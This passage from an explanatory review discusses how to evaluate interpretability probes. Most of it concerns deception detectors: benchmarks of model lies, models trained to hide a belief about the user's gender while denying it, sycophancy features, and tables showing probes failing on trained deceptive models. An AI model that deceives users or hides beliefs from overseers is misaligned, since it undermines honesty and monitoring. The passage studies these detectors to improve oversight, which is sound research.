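| Best probe for each dataset, chosen on the test data | 0.797 |

Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the last figure is an upper limit found with hindsight. To test whether the choices were more than luck, they randomly split each dataset in half ten times. The best probe on one half was also the best on the other in 45 per cent of cases, compared with about 6 per cent by chance. So different datasets do favour different probes, but the best probe often differs between halves of the same dataset. The fair score for choosing a probe this way is its AUC on the other half.

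They also made artificial datasets for the 16 types, so they knew in advance which probe should do best. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 types, compared with about 3 types expected by chance, and it beat the standard probe for 12. This supports choosing a probe by type, although it worked for only some types. Anyone choosing among segmentation standards can use the same two checks.

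### Adequate for what

A scheme can suit one purpose and fail another, so a claim that the scheme is at fault is incomplete unless it names the purpose. *Multilingual Grammatical Error Annotation* adopts LTP-style words for marking grammatical errors because they are closer to native speakers' intuitions. A search engine might do better with shorter units, which let a query for "museum" find the name of a particular museum.

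Agreement with people doesn't guarantee usefulness. *H+ Embedding* (2026) describes a search method that groups words into phrases. Across 168 queries, phrases that matched one annotator's more closely didn't improve the search more (correlation 0.007). But the annotators barely agreed with each other (kappa 0.166), and unreliable labels weaken any measured correlation. If the match scores were similarly unreliable, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.12, which can't be reliably distinguished from zero with 168 queries. The result is a reason to test usefulness directly, but it doesn't show that human phrase boundaries are irrelevant to search.

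### Matching a label and having the concept

Even a perfect match with an undisputed label doesn't establish that the model has the concept. Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model is sycophantic, flattering users or telling them what they want to hear. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that a system can be sycophantic without activating the concept of sycophancy, or even having it. For example, a child who praises every adult may not know what flattery is. The feature might represent something simpler that accompanies sycophancy, such as enthusiastic praise.

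The match score can't distinguish these possibilities if they coincide in the test data. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic. If the two always change together, no method can use those data to identify either one separately.

Whether a model has a concept just because one of its features fires in all the right cases, including new ones, depends on what counts as having a concept. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) take a practical view of beliefs, on which a system has a belief to the extent that assuming so predicts its behaviour. Applied to concepts, this view requires more than one kind of success, but no particular inner symbol. A model with the concept of sycophancy should, for example, recognise flattery in a conversation between other people and be able to avoid flattery in its own replies when asked.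 A feature that fires only during the model's own flattery would be weak evidence of that wider ability.

Interventions can rule out some of the simpler explanations. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matches features with human labels, then tests them on pairs of images that differ in exactly one concept. A good feature should respond to that change in the right direction, and not to other changes. The Chinese string 把手 allows a similar test because it is one word when it means "handle" and two words in its other sense. If a readout changes when only the surrounding sentence is changed, it can't be relying on those characters alone.

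Changing the activations adds evidence about what the model uses. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activations predict refusal | Refusal can be decoded at this layer | Whether the model represents refusal there |
| Changing the activations changes refusals | This intervention affects refusal under the tested conditions | Whether it is the only mechanism, or works on new attempts to evade refusal |

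Neither result proves that the model has a concept of refusal. An intervention might increase refusals only because it makes the model more cautious in general. Testing whether the intervention also changes tone, accuracy and answers to harmless questions would narrow the possible explanations.

### Deception as a disputed category

Probes for deception face all these problems. Safety researchers want to detect strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label. For instance, a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned an automatic response without any aim of misleading them.

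Benchmarks also use different rules. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes several parts of one collection, and each rule leaves room for doubt:

| Test | What counts as a lie | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | The model follows an instruction to misrepresent itself, for example as human | The instruction may change what the model believes |
| Gender secret | The model denies knowing the user's gender but shows that knowledge elsewhere | The denial may be an automatic response |
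| Harm-pressure choice | The model gives a wrong answer to a dangerous question it can answer correctly | The model may be refusing in the only format allowed |

Smith and colleagues found evidence for two of these doubts. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, they had great difficulty getting it to stop claiming to be Qwen, which suggests that the prompt had changed its belief. In an early version of the harm-pressure test, Google's Gemma chose a wrong answer and then often said that it had done so deliberately, which does not look like an attempt to deceive.

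Role-play is another kind of disputed item. One test from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, has the model play a secret service agent who conceals a security breach from the president. Gemini answered with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. The benchmark would label the answer dishonest, but the model may not have been trying to fool anyone. If a probe doesn't flag the answer, its disagreement with the label doesn't show that it would miss strategic deception.

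Wrong labels also limit the score a perfect detector can reach. If 30 per cent of the responses labelled as lies weren't lies, and the honest labels were all correct, a perfect detector would flag only 70 per cent of the supposed lies. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the supposed lies and its accuracy on the honest responses, would be 0.85.

Cooney and colleagues tried to get better labels. They surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They then trained 13 models to hold a belief and deny it, and kept only responses where the written reasoning showed the belief. They also tested some beliefs indirectly. One model denied knowing that the user was female, yet used feminine forms when it translated the user's sentence into French. This evidence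 is separate from the labels, because the translation task includes no question about the belief.

Three detectors did much worse on these models than on models that had simply received an instruction to lie:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUC, instructed | AUC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
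| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe is trained to distinguish activations under honest instructions from activations under deceptive ones. The second probe reads the activations when the model answers a question about whether it lied, and the third detector uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy is close to chance, but it still ranks many lies above honest responses, with an AUC of 0.75. The threshold, which the researchers had set on ordinary conversations, therefore explains part of the failure.

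Cooney and colleagues also instructed ordinary models to keep the user's gender secret, without training them to do so, which helps separate the effect of training from that of the task. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still did badly, so their failure doesn't depend on training. The "Did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its lower score on the trained models is probably due to their training.

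A fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained models. But the researchers acknowledge that the labels weren't independent of the detector, because they had used the same reasoning to select the examples. This circularity is hard to avoid, because verifying that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. The test can therefore include only lies that some method can already detect.

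A score can also show that a probe tracks something other than the label. On one part of MASK, Natarajan and colleagues' standard probe had an AUC of 0.374. A score that far below 0.5 suggests a systematic reversal, in which the probe tends to rate honest responses as more deceptive than dishonest ones. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson and answered truthfully about a software fault, and the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to a departure from the assigned role, which would mean that it tracks a consistent distinction other than the one between honest and dishonest answers.

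The scheme's 16 types of deception may be finer than the distinctions in the model. Probes for six of the types, including evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies, gave highly correlated scores (0.84 to 0.97). The model may represent these six types similarly, or the method for training probes may produce similar probes whatever the model represents. Researchers could help decide between these explanations by finding responses that fit some of the types but not others, then intervening on each probe's direction.

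How strong the evidence must be depends on how the detector will be used. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a detector that helps auditors decide what to investigate from one that supports a confident claim about what a model believes. A moderately accurate probe could help auditors even if it partly detects general misbehaviour. To support a claim about belief, a researcher should state the rule behind the labels, such as "a false statement that contradicts a belief shown in the model's reasoning", and report role-play, automatic responses and changed beliefs separately. A high score would then support a claim about that kind of falsehood, but a claim about strategic deception would need examples in which misleading someone served the model's purpose.
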